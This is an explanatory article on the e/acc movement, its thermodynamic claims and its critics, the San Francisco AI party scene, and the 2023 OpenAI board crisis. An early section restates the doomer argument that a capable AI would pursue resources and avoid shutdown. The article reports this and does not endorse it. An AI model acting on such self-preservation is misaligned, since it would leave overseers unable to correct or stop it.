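# Effective accelerationism and the AI "doomers" in San Francisco, 2023–24

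## What did effective accelerationists and their opponents believe?

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement whose followers want artificial intelligence and other technology to advance as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. It got its name in 2022, and by late 2023 it had become a visible faction in San Francisco's AI industry. Its followers defined themselves against people who feared that advanced AI would kill everyone. Many of those people belonged to an older movement, effective altruism, and the name "effective accelerationism" is a play on its name.

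### Effective altruism and the fear of AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill urged people to give a tenth of their income to the charities that did most with each dollar, such as distributors of malaria nets. Some effective altruists then applied this reasoning to the far future. They argued that if future people count as much as people alive now, and could vastly outnumber them, even a small cut in the risk of human extinction might do more good than a great deal of aid to people today. AI came to dominate this part of the movement, especially after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Many effective altruists continued to work on poverty or farm animal welfare.

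The worry about AI is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded a research institute in 2000 to build a superhuman machine quickly. He soon concluded that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and turned the institute to that problem. In 2009 he set up LessWrong, a website about clear thinking, whose readers call themselves rationalists. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily in the San Francisco Bay Area, though each group has members who don't belong to the other.

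Both groups talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, and p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI will destroy humanity. A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. The label is often mocking, and many people called doomers dislike it. E/acc followers also use "decel", short for decelerationist, as an insult for anyone who wants to slow technology down.

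The doomers argued that people are building machines that may become much smarter than humans, and that no one knows how to give such machines safe goals. Engineers adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour in training looks right, rather than writing down its goals, which leaves open what it would pursue in situations that training never covered. Intelligence would not guarantee kindness, because a very capable system could in principle serve almost any goal, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If the system is smarter than its overseers, they may not get a second chance to give it safe goals.

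Every step of this argument can be disputed, including whether trained systems have stable goals and whether danger would arrive too suddenly for anyone to correct it. Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was almost certain and wanted a worldwide halt, but someone with a p(doom) of only 5 per cent could still see that as a reason to go slower, given what is at stake.

### The argument of the *Notes*

In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos wrote a post, quoted at the start of The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, "Introducing effective accelerationism." Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Two other pseudonymous writers, Swarthy and Bayeslord, published early essays on effective accelerationism (e/acc), and in July 2022 Verdon set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of remarks he said he had put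 together quickly. Much of what surrounded the theory was joking, but when someone in the EA Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* suggested that the whole thing was ironic, another user answered that its followers mostly seemed earnest and thought of themselves as the good guys.

Verdon began with an idea from physics called dissipative adaptation. Jeremy England, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed that matter steadily driven by an outside energy source tends to rearrange itself so as to absorb more of that energy and shed it as heat. Verdon took this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in sunlight or petrol, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread into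 disorder. In Verdon's view, living things copy themselves because more copies burn more energy, and evolution is a special case of the same principle. He saw intelligence as a faster version of it, since a creature that can spot patterns finds new resources within a lifetime, and held that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale.

He then applied the idea to society. He described companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources and are made of people as bodies are made of cells. In his view, markets direct resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is a form of intelligence. Mother Jones quotes Jezos calling charity "a waste", because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and advising people to invest in start-ups instead.

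In a footnote, Verdon traced the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land treated technology and markets as one self-reinforcing process, technocapital, which was escaping human control and heading for a singularity. He drew on French philosophy, cybernetics and horror fiction, and gave humans no assurance that they would enjoy the outcome. E/acc kept Land's account of the process and where it was heading, but was optimistic about it. Verdon argued from thermodynamics and promised a larger and smarter civilization. Some readers of the older accelerationism thought e/acc had dropped the best part of it. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) described accelerationism as a name for a revolutionary sentiment, and called e/acc embarrassing because its leaders had removed that sentiment entirely.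 The complaint describes e/acc fairly, since left-wing accelerationists had hoped that capitalism, pushed hard enough, would turn into something else, whereas Verdon wanted more of it.

#### Variety and control

Verdon's case against regulation rests on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population's mean fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ. For example, if two types are equally common and one leaves 1 copy of itself while the other leaves 3, mean fitness is 2. Each type is 1 away from the mean, so the variance is 1. In the next generation, the second type outnumbers the first by three to one, and mean fitness rises to (1 × ¼) + (3 × ¾) = 2.5. The rise of 0.5 equals the variance divided by the original mean.

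"Fitness" here means only how many copies a type makes of itself. If the two types are firms, and the second spreads faster because its product is addictive, the arithmetic is the same, and selection favors the second firm whether or not anyone is better off.

A second difficulty is that competition uses up the variety Verdon wants to protect. One generation later in the example, the variance has dropped to 0.75 because the faster type is taking over. The mean therefore rises by only 0.3, and it can never pass 3. The need for new variety is a good argument for letting people experiment, and possibly for stopping one company from buying all the others.

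Verdon also objected to top-down control on grounds that had little to do with biology. He argued that regulators use simple models to predict what an intervention will do, while society is chaotic and only partly visible to them. In his view, total surveillance would not help, because any plan that humans can put into words is too crude to steer a society. He added that hierarchies fail badly when their leaders are corrupt, and that information degrades on its way up to those leaders. He concluded that the market should find uses for new technologies.

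Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in the 1940s. It is a strong argument against planning a whole economy, but a much weaker one against particular rules, because a government can ban lead in petrol without a model of society. And if no one can foresee the effects of regulating a powerful new technology, the effects of releasing it are also unpredictable.

#### The "will of the universe"

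Verdon said that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which he meant a physical bias towards civilizations that find and use ever more free energy. Most of that energy lies beyond the solar system, and he thought minds would have to leave biology behind to reach it. E/acc therefore has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon called himself a post-humanist and compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. He argued that humans would never have existed if every species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots.

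This alarmed outsiders most, and it is easy to overstate. Verdon said he would not insist that humans remain the main bearers of intelligence, not that he wanted people dead. Many rationalists would also happily live as digital minds, but they disagree with him about whether the winners of an unrestrained competition would have anything in them worth valuing. Verdon answered that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. Much depends on this claim, but he gave no evidence for it.

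### Does the physics support the conclusion?

The "exponentially" in Verdon's claim goes back to a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Crooks compared a process with the same process run backwards. The odds of reversal fall exponentially as the process sheds more heat. A billiard ball that has rolled to a stop will not, in practice, draw the heat back out of the cloth and return to the cue. By itself, this result does not show which of two different futures is more likely. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, raises this point about dissipative adaptation, calling the idea "still somewhat controversial" and noting that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal but not necessarily more likely than other paths from the same start.

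England and two colleagues did try to compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a system that an outside force is driving and that might end up in state A or state B. In slightly simplified notation, their result is

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that state, so disorder helps. R is the chance of going back again in the same time, which is higher when no tall energy barrier stands in the way, so easily reached states do better. Ψ is the average heat shed on the way, divided by temperature. Φ reflects how much that heat varies from one run to another.

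Verdon's principle keeps the Ψ term and omits the other three. Perunov and colleagues claimed only an "all-things-equal" tendency towards reliable dissipation. They warned that maximizing Ψ alone does not identify the likely outcome, and that much of the heat in such a system can come from cycles that repeat without building anything. Their work does offer Verdon some support, because they held that their account and Darwin's become the same when the system consists of things that copy themselves.

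The simulations show the tendency in some systems and the reverse in others. England and Jordan Horowitz modelled a soup of 25 reacting chemicals in which an outside source boosted some of the reactions. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017), the soup often settled into equilibrium, but it reached rare states of intense activity four times more often than expected. Those states ranked in the 99th percentile for how hard the outside source was driving them. In another simulation, by Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England, particles came to absorb more energy over time. Yet Marsh quotes the same three researchers on a toy chemical reaction whose end states were "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors".

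England did not present this as a law of history. He told Quanta Magazine that he was not claiming to know where life as we know it came from. Eugene Shakhnovich, a Harvard chemist who had once supervised him, called any link to biology "pure and shameless speculations". A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* pointed to a 2015 paper in which England warned that the idea should seem too simple to be true. Verdon derived consciousness from thermodynamics, but according to Nautilus' *How Do You Say “Life” in Physics?* (2016), England avoided the word as too loaded.

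The LessWrong essay is the most thorough check of e/acc's physics. It accepts England's derivation but notes that it applies only to a system in contact with a heat bath and driven by an outside force that does work on it. A puddle struck by lightning qualifies, and so does the Earth under the sun. The universe as a whole does not, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside is driving it, so the theory cannot reveal what e/acc calls the will of the universe. Even on Earth the theory predicts little. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil, and Mercury absorbs roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life.

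Entropy is an even worse guide to what the universe favors. Supermassive black holes hold about 25 orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars, according to the figures in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. Someone trying to maximize entropy would therefore do better to drop the biosphere into a black hole than to let it grow.

#### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics had held up, a tendency in nature gives no one a reason to promote it. The LessWrong writer observed that nature also had a tendency towards infant death, and people fought it. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made the same objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) still makes the early e/acc texts' leap from tendency to reason. It calls growth in computing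 a "physical imperative" of the universe and answers the question of whether to halt it with "an unequivocal no".

Verdon could reply that he never relied on physics alone, since he also thinks that more intelligence and more civilization are good. Many people agree, including doomers, who object that haste could forfeit an enormous future. But if the argument rests on this value, it doesn't need the thermodynamics. The thermodynamic standard also doesn't distinguish the future accelerationists want from the one doomers fear, because a machine that killed everyone and covered the planet in solar panels and data centres would capture free energy very effectively.

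Thermodynamics can't be used to decide how fast AI should develop either. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to see, because the speed of a change depends on the barriers to it. England's equation does account for limited time, but it estimates what is likely to happen by a given moment, not whether that timing is desirable. Releasing energy faster isn't necessarily better, since a forest fire does so much faster than a living forest. Whether AGI should arrive in five years or in thirty depends on what people would gain by having it sooner and what they could learn by waiting.

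#### "Resistance is futile"

According to the e/acc manifesto quoted by Studio Dirt, technocapital cannot be stopped and going back is not an option. If so, there is no point in asking whether anyone should promote it, and the sensible course is to help steer what is coming. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, published by Techdirt, called this determinism the dangerous part of e/acc because it treats human agency as largely irrelevant and serious debate as futile.

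The claim that the process is unstoppable is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the programme, because an unstoppable process needs no movement to speed it up and regulators cannot threaten it. The LessWrong writer put this more bluntly, saying that people who fall out of an aeroplane do not get to choose whether to obey gravity. Yet Verdon complained in the *Notes* that over-regulation "slows down progress", conceding that politics can change the pace.

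A more modest version of the argument still stands. A country or company that holds back may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a pause. But this argument depends on rivals and incentives rather than entropy, and a treaty or common rule could change those incentives.

### The case that needs no physics

Much of what e/acc's followers wanted in practice can be defended without any of this. If advanced AI is as powerful as both sides expect, whoever controls it will have great power over everyone else, so it looks dangerous for three companies or one government to hold the only strong models, even if the models follow instructions exactly. Licensing rules could make that more likely, because large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff and small ones cannot. Economists call it regulatory capture when large companies shape rules to protect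 themselves from competitors. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lets outsiders study it and build on it without asking permission. Delaying AI would also mean more deaths from disease if AI would have found treatments sooner.

A person can believe all of that, think the thermodynamics is nonsense and still hope that humans stay in charge. Doomers also give practical replies. They say that no one can recall published weights after a dangerous use turns up, and that competing labs have reasons to skimp on testing. They add that a balance of power among many AIs protects people only if the AIs, or those who run them, still have some reason to care what happens to people. Some people on both sides argued case by case, with evidence, about which models to worry about, what rules to adopt and how large the risk was, but a dispute over licensing thresholds was harder to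 turn into a slogan than "the will of the universe."

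## How did an online joke become a San Francisco party scene?

In 2022 Verdon, as Beff Jezos, and Bayeslord talked on Twitter Spaces, a live audio feature that let anyone host a conversation and let strangers listen or ask to speak. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of a later Space with the investor Marc Andreessen, Bayeslord recalled talking to five or ten people, maybe twenty, at three or four in the morning. Effective altruism was popular, Verdon said, "and we decided to troll them a bit." He thought another user, Zesty, who had since drifted away from Twitter, had come up with the name e/acc.

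The Free Press says the movement began in a late-night Space in May 2022 and names only Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. In March 2023, Bayeslord described a more gradual start. He said they had been talking in Spaces a year earlier, until someone took notes on a 2 a.m. conversation with an audience of five and posted them on Substack, a newsletter service. His version is more plausible because Jezos announced the name in May 2022, so the movement must already have existed in some form. At least four pseudonymous people were involved, including Zesty and Swarthy.

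According to The New Atlantis, several users responded to the announcement by asking what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticizes the industry, called its promoters "absolutely bonkers". In *The Automation Race*, a New York Times column of December 2023, Kevin Roose admitted that he had at first dismissed them as Twitter addicts "turning warmed-over Ayn Rand into edgy memes". By the time he wrote the column, The Free Press was reporting that Spaces took place several times a week, with up to 10,000 listeners.

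The jokes helped the movement spread. Verdon said that to survive on a site where an algorithm decides what people see, a post needed "high memetic fitness", meaning it had to be catchy enough for others to repeat.

### Verdon and Extropic

Verdon, a French-Canadian who was 31 when Roose wrote about him, has a doctorate in applied mathematics and quantum information. At Google he worked on quantum machine learning, which tries to use quantum computers to find patterns in data. Deep Tech Week's speaker biography, *Beff Jezos*, credits him with pioneering TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for this work. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale introduces him as the head of quantum deep learning at X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects.

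He said in the March 2023 Space that he had started posting under a false name because he and the others, all machine-learning engineers at large companies, wanted to say what they thought without a public relations department editing it. He also said that some of his friends who worked on powerful technologies had grown depressed because everyone around them treated the work as harmful and overpaid. His answer was "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

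Verdon founded Extropic, which designs AI chips, in 2022, the same year the movement began. Generative AI models pick at random among possible outputs, favouring those that their training made more likely. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress the natural electrical noise in their circuits, then use more to calculate numbers that look random. Extropic wants to use the noise itself as the source of randomness. Its chips could succeed or fail regardless of whether the movement is right about the universe, but the company and the movement share a vocabulary. Verdon promised a computer built from the principles of thermodynamics "like an alien would."

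That line comes from Verdon's statement announcing $14.1 million of seed funding, just after Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Beff Jezos. Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, was among the investors. They had presumably committed their money before the unmasking, though some may have known who Jezos was. The persona certainly helped Verdon afterwards. It got him onto podcasts such as the one hosted by Joe Lonsdale, himself an investor, and Deep Tech Week billed him under his pseudonym as a speaker people would come to see.

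Progress on the chips has lagged behind the publicity. In October 2025 Extropic showed its first hardware, a small board for developers to experiment with, and released software for simulating its chips on ordinary hardware. The company estimated that its design could match a graphics processor on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. That estimate rests largely on simulation, and the task is much simpler than running a chatbot.

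### Grimes argues with the founders

In March 2023 the Canadian musician Grimes, who has children with Elon Musk, joined Verdon and Bayeslord in a Space to continue what she called a "good natured joust", roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*. Grimes said repeatedly that she was against doomerism, but she objected to e/acc's tone. She said posts that had been harmless among friends were now reaching people who took them literally, and talk of an unstoppable train was frightening non-profits into seeking the regulation e/acc dreaded. She said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for top-down rules because of what e/acc accounts were posting. She also asked Verdon and Bayeslord to go easier on Yudkowsky.

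Verdon declined. He said the doomer "mind virus" made some people depressed or even suicidal, and that ridicule could calm them down. He saw e/acc as the weaker party, "just some anons on twitter" opposing people whom executives at multibillion-dollar companies listened to. He warned that those companies would use the fear of AI to achieve regulatory capture if no one resisted.

Bayeslord was milder and had nothing against alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He praised the AI company Anthropic for studying what goes on inside its models. He opposed requiring a licence to use a powerful chip, or hoping that a skirmish in Taiwan would destroy the factories that make such chips. Verdon claimed that e/acc was probably "more pro-alignment than a lot of the doomers", who he said had given up on alignment.

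The speakers disagreed about how cautious to be with powerful AI. One, whom the transcript calls Amjad, complained that OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and that such caution had set everyone back three years. He said people were now running Llama, a model from Facebook's parent company, on their laptops, and nothing terrible had happened. Grimes replied that a few quiet days proved little. After her home address leaked, she said, a year went by before someone turned up to try to kill her. She wanted high barriers to the most powerful systems and suggested slowing AI a little while people worked on enhancing human intelligence, which made her a "decel" in e/acc's vocabulary. Towards the end, Bayeslord said he was still struggling to find the real points of tension, and Grimes answered that there weren't any, only bad communication.

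She had also noticed that people at parties who just wanted to understand how the models worked had started apologizing at length before saying so, in case anyone took them for doomers.

### Cerebral Valley and Berkeley

Those parties were multiplying. Early in 2023 people began to call the streets around Hayes Valley, near the centre of San Francisco, "Cerebral Valley". Young AI workers shared large houses there, often living, coding and showing off their projects in the same rooms. Mission Local (2023) counted about 75 AI events in the city that September. At one of them, in a members' common room called The Commons, a young man presented a browser extension that picked out the AI events worth attending from online listings.

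Very little of this was e/acc's doing. On 31 March an estimated 5,000 people had crowded into the Exploratorium, a science museum on the waterfront, for an evening on open-source AI hosted by the New York start-up Hugging Face, according to Axios' *San Francisco AI party takes "Woodstock" mantle* (2023). Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, organized a six-day festival called SF Tech Week, with deep breathing and tea drinking on the programme. Woo, in *What Doom Loop?*, described it as an attempt to shift the mood of the city. (The "doom loop" was local shorthand for empty offices and shrinking tax revenue, and had nothing to do with AI.)

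The two camps also went to the same places. In August 2023 the physicist Michael Nielsen spoke before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer*, at the invitation of Jason Benn, the founder of a cluster of shared homes called the Neighborhood. Many people in the audience worked on AI. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) described meeting a senior person from a well-known AI start-up at a party, who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about 50 per cent. Nielsen asked why they worked there. The person replied that they still thought it was true, but "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen had heard milder versions of this several times, and had also met plenty of AI people who sincerely considered safety a minor problem. In San Francisco a high p(doom) evidently did not stop someone from building the technology, so a person's label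 was a poor guide to what they did at work.

The doomers' social life centred on Berkeley, across the bay, where Yudkowsky's research institute has its office and many rationalists share houses. They tended to hold dinners rather than dance parties. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the chances of catastrophe, was one of the hosts. FAR.Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers, advertised an evening with 45 minutes for dinner and an hour and a half for discussion. According to FAR.Labs' *Communication Gaps in AI Safety*, the guests were to consider why warnings of catastrophe so often fail to persuade the public, and whether the field's messaging was hurting its own cause, which was much the same question Grimes had put to e/acc.

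### "Keep AI Open"

On Monday 6 November 2023, OpenAI held its first conference for software developers in downtown San Francisco and announced that customers would be able to make their own versions of ChatGPT. A few hours later and a few blocks away, more than 300 people went to a party called "Keep AI Open" at 1015 Folsom, a three-storey nightclub. It passed for an afterparty to the conference, but The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party* notes that OpenAI did not sponsor it. The timing was a deliberate criticism of OpenAI, which kept the weights of its main models private and sold access to them, the kind of control the party's name opposed.

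Roose described a mostly young and male crowd under coloured lights, with anime images on the screens. A banner read "Accelerate or Die". Another sign showed a diagram of a neural network with the words "Come and Take It", a slogan from the Texas Revolution, when settlers in 1835 dared Mexican soldiers to seize their cannon. American gun owners often print the slogan under a picture of a rifle. Replacing the rifle with a neural network presented AI as something citizens should keep out of the government's hands. An AI start-up handed out fliers promising access to "the messenger to the gods".

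The DJ was Grimes. MusicTech's *Grimes performs at event calling for looser AI rules* (2023) reports that she told the crowd, "I think we need to find ways to be safer about AI." She also said she disagreed with the party's sentiment. Her comments were predictable, since she had argued in March that powerful models should be hard to get hold of. The San Francisco Standard, the local paper that The Fader relied on, reported that only seven guests were dancing.

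Roose called the evening "a coming-out bash of sorts" for the movement. He also mentioned other parties and hackathons (events where programmers build something in a day or two) in the Bay Area and beyond. Few of these are documented in detail, and "Keep AI Open" is the only e/acc gathering of 2023–24 that several publications described. In December 2023, The Free Press described a community that still bonded mostly online. The e/acc party scene was therefore small, amounting to one well-attended night with a famous DJ in a city that hosted dozens of AI events a month.

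### What the investors added

The people who had joined the movement made it seem larger than its parties. Andreessen, an investor who had co-founded the web browser company Netscape, appeared in the founders' Spaces in early 2023 and later added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile. In October he published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which ran to several thousand words, largely in sentences beginning "We believe". It argued that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth and that free markets are the best way to produce it. Andreessen wrote that there was no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology." He called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder", and listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names under which technology's enemies campaign. The manifesto ended with a list of "patron saints" that included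 Beff Jezos and Bayeslord alongside Adam Smith and Andy Warhol.

The manifesto brought e/acc's attitude to readers who would never have listened to a Space at 3 a.m., but it also made opponents. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune (2023), wrote the same month that such futurism was "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth. Grimes had given the founders a similar warning in private terms seven months earlier, but they had not heeded it.

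Tan, who invested in Extropic, also endorsed e/acc. The New Atlantis lists Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the software company Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official, as other admirers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked "you cannot outaccelerate me" in a 2022 reply to one of Beff Jezos's tweets, but he did not call himself e/acc. Will DePue, an OpenAI employee, designed the movement's logo, a rising exponential curve.

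Some supporters attached the e/acc label to things they were already doing. Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, told The Free Press that e/acc was fighting a "two-front war", against the doomers and for San Francisco. He called GrowSF, a group that campaigns for more housing and better-funded police, the "first physical manifestation" of e/acc. But GrowSF is older than e/acc, and people can support more housing without having a view on AI.

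#### Belief and self-interest

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that e/acc, like effective altruism, puts only a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator make money when start-ups grow fast, and licences or mandatory tests would slow many start-ups down. Verdon also had a financial stake. When he presented himself in March 2023 as an ex-employee and a nobody, he was already running an AI chip company, and according to Fortune few people knew of the connection until December. Listeners who heard his co-host argue against licences for AI chips therefore could not take Verdon's stake into account.

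Adherents gave other reasons. Augustus Doricko, the 23-year-old founder of Rainmaker, a cloud-seeding company near Los Angeles, told The Free Press that God drove him to build. He saw e/acc as his generation's revolt against the "death cult" of climate despair and other apocalyptic fears it had grown up with. Antonio García Martínez, a tech founder and author, saw e/acc as a return to the Silicon Valley he had joined in 2008, before its rebels became the establishment. He in turn accused the biggest companies of self-interest, saying they backed safety rules to "keep a lot of start-up upstarts from competing".

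The movement began before investors backed it, which suggests that its early adherents were sincere. Talking to five strangers at two in the morning is an unlikely way to lobby, and an engineer at Google gains little by posting anonymously. Verdon's account of colleagues who wanted permission to feel proud of their work also explains why the message spread among people with no investment fund to protect. Self-interest better explains why investors gave the year-old joke money and a much larger audience in 2023, though they may also have believed in it. Their motives don't settle whether AI rules would be good or bad, but they are a reason to check claims about the cost of those rules against evidence from someone with less at stake.

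### From the nightclub to the mansion

By early 2025 e/acc's followers had allies in government. Ecstatic Integration reports that they celebrated Donald Trump's election victory and then Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris that February, which called for lighter regulation of AI. A year later The Paris End (2026) called accelerationism "somewhat mainstream", and by then people in San Francisco were hosting its original philosopher.

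VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* is an eyewitness account of a private party to welcome Nick Land to the city. It doesn't date the party, but the writer watched the San Jose Sharks lose 4–2 to the Colorado Avalanche the next day. *Sharks at Avalanche* lists that game on a Wednesday, which was 4 February 2026, so the party was on Tuesday 3 February.

Wolf Tivy, who founded the magazine Palladium, hosted the event. Guests told VICE's writer that the mansion belonged to David Holz, the head of the AI image company Midjourney. Tivy had asked for no alcohol or drugs. Small children crawled around the stage while Land answered questions for an hour about Calvinism, simulation theory and cosmic despair. He was then joined by Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with a monarch who governs like a chief executive. Land had praised Yarvin's work in 2012, but the two had never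 met. Yarvin talked so much that people in the audience got out their phones. Land said he would still like the world to break up into a patchwork of tiny states.

Some of the same people attended, but it was not an e/acc event, and VICE's account mentions neither Verdon nor the movement. Land's politics are also much darker than anything in the *Notes*. Grimes was there and talked with Land. So was Justin Murphy, a podcaster whom The Free Press had interviewed in 2023 as a self-described accelerationist. Murphy said "The siege mentality is over!" and wondered why the speakers had been so gloomy now that his side had AI, crypto and power.

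## Was the OpenAI board crisis a fight between accelerationists and effective altruists?

On Friday 17 November 2023, eleven days after the "Keep AI Open" party, the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within hours, e/acc's followers decided that effective altruists had tried to stop an accelerationist. Later evidence, much of it given under oath, suggests the dispute was mainly about honesty. Four directors no longer believed what Altman told them, and their worries about AI made this harder to overlook.

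### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. The board included Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president. The other four members were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

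Those four voted Altman out. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples, so outsiders had to guess what they meant.

Brockman lost the chairmanship and quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but according to Fortune (2023) she soon moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Late on Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to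 Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

### Why it looked like a plot by effective altruists

The Free Press described the crisis as "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future", and concluded from Altman's return that "the e/accs are in control". It said that two of the directors who fired him supported effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI safety and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in return for a board seat. Lawfare calls her the most notable of the board's "serious critics of rapid AI development".

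In October 2023, Toner also co-wrote a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Two years later, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever called publishing the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said he had at one point supported removing her from the board. Part of the deposition is online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

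Sutskever also described a meeting in the days after the dismissal at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. By his account, Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

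Both episodes show that some directors put the mission ahead of the company, but neither explains why they had dismissed Altman. Toner's answer was also less eccentric than it sounded, because OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury in 2026 that non-profits have no owners and that their directors must be faithful to the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

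### What the directors were worried about

Before he took the job, Shear asked the board why it had removed Sam Altman. On 20 November Shear (2023) wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". He added that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. That support makes it unlikely that the directors wanted to halt AI development, though some readers on LessWrong pointed out that the word "specific" leaves room for a more general worry about safety.

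The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board removed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

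OpenAI had an obvious interest in a finding that let Altman stay, and OODAloop (2024) notes that the company did not release the full report. But other parts of the summary were less convenient for Altman. The lawyers concluded that the board had accurately stated its reasons in its original announcement, and Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith.

In May 2024, Toner gave examples on a podcast. She said that Altman had spent years "withholding information" and in some cases "outright lying to the board", and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She added that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures, and had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after her paper came out. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds,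 because OpenAI's staff had expected a low-key research preview and a closely related model had been available to developers for months. Still, Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board at the time and has four children with Musk, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

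#### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever, who did most to set the dismissal in motion, had no known role in effective altruism. He said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it impossible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left in 2023, which shifted the board's balance. At the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

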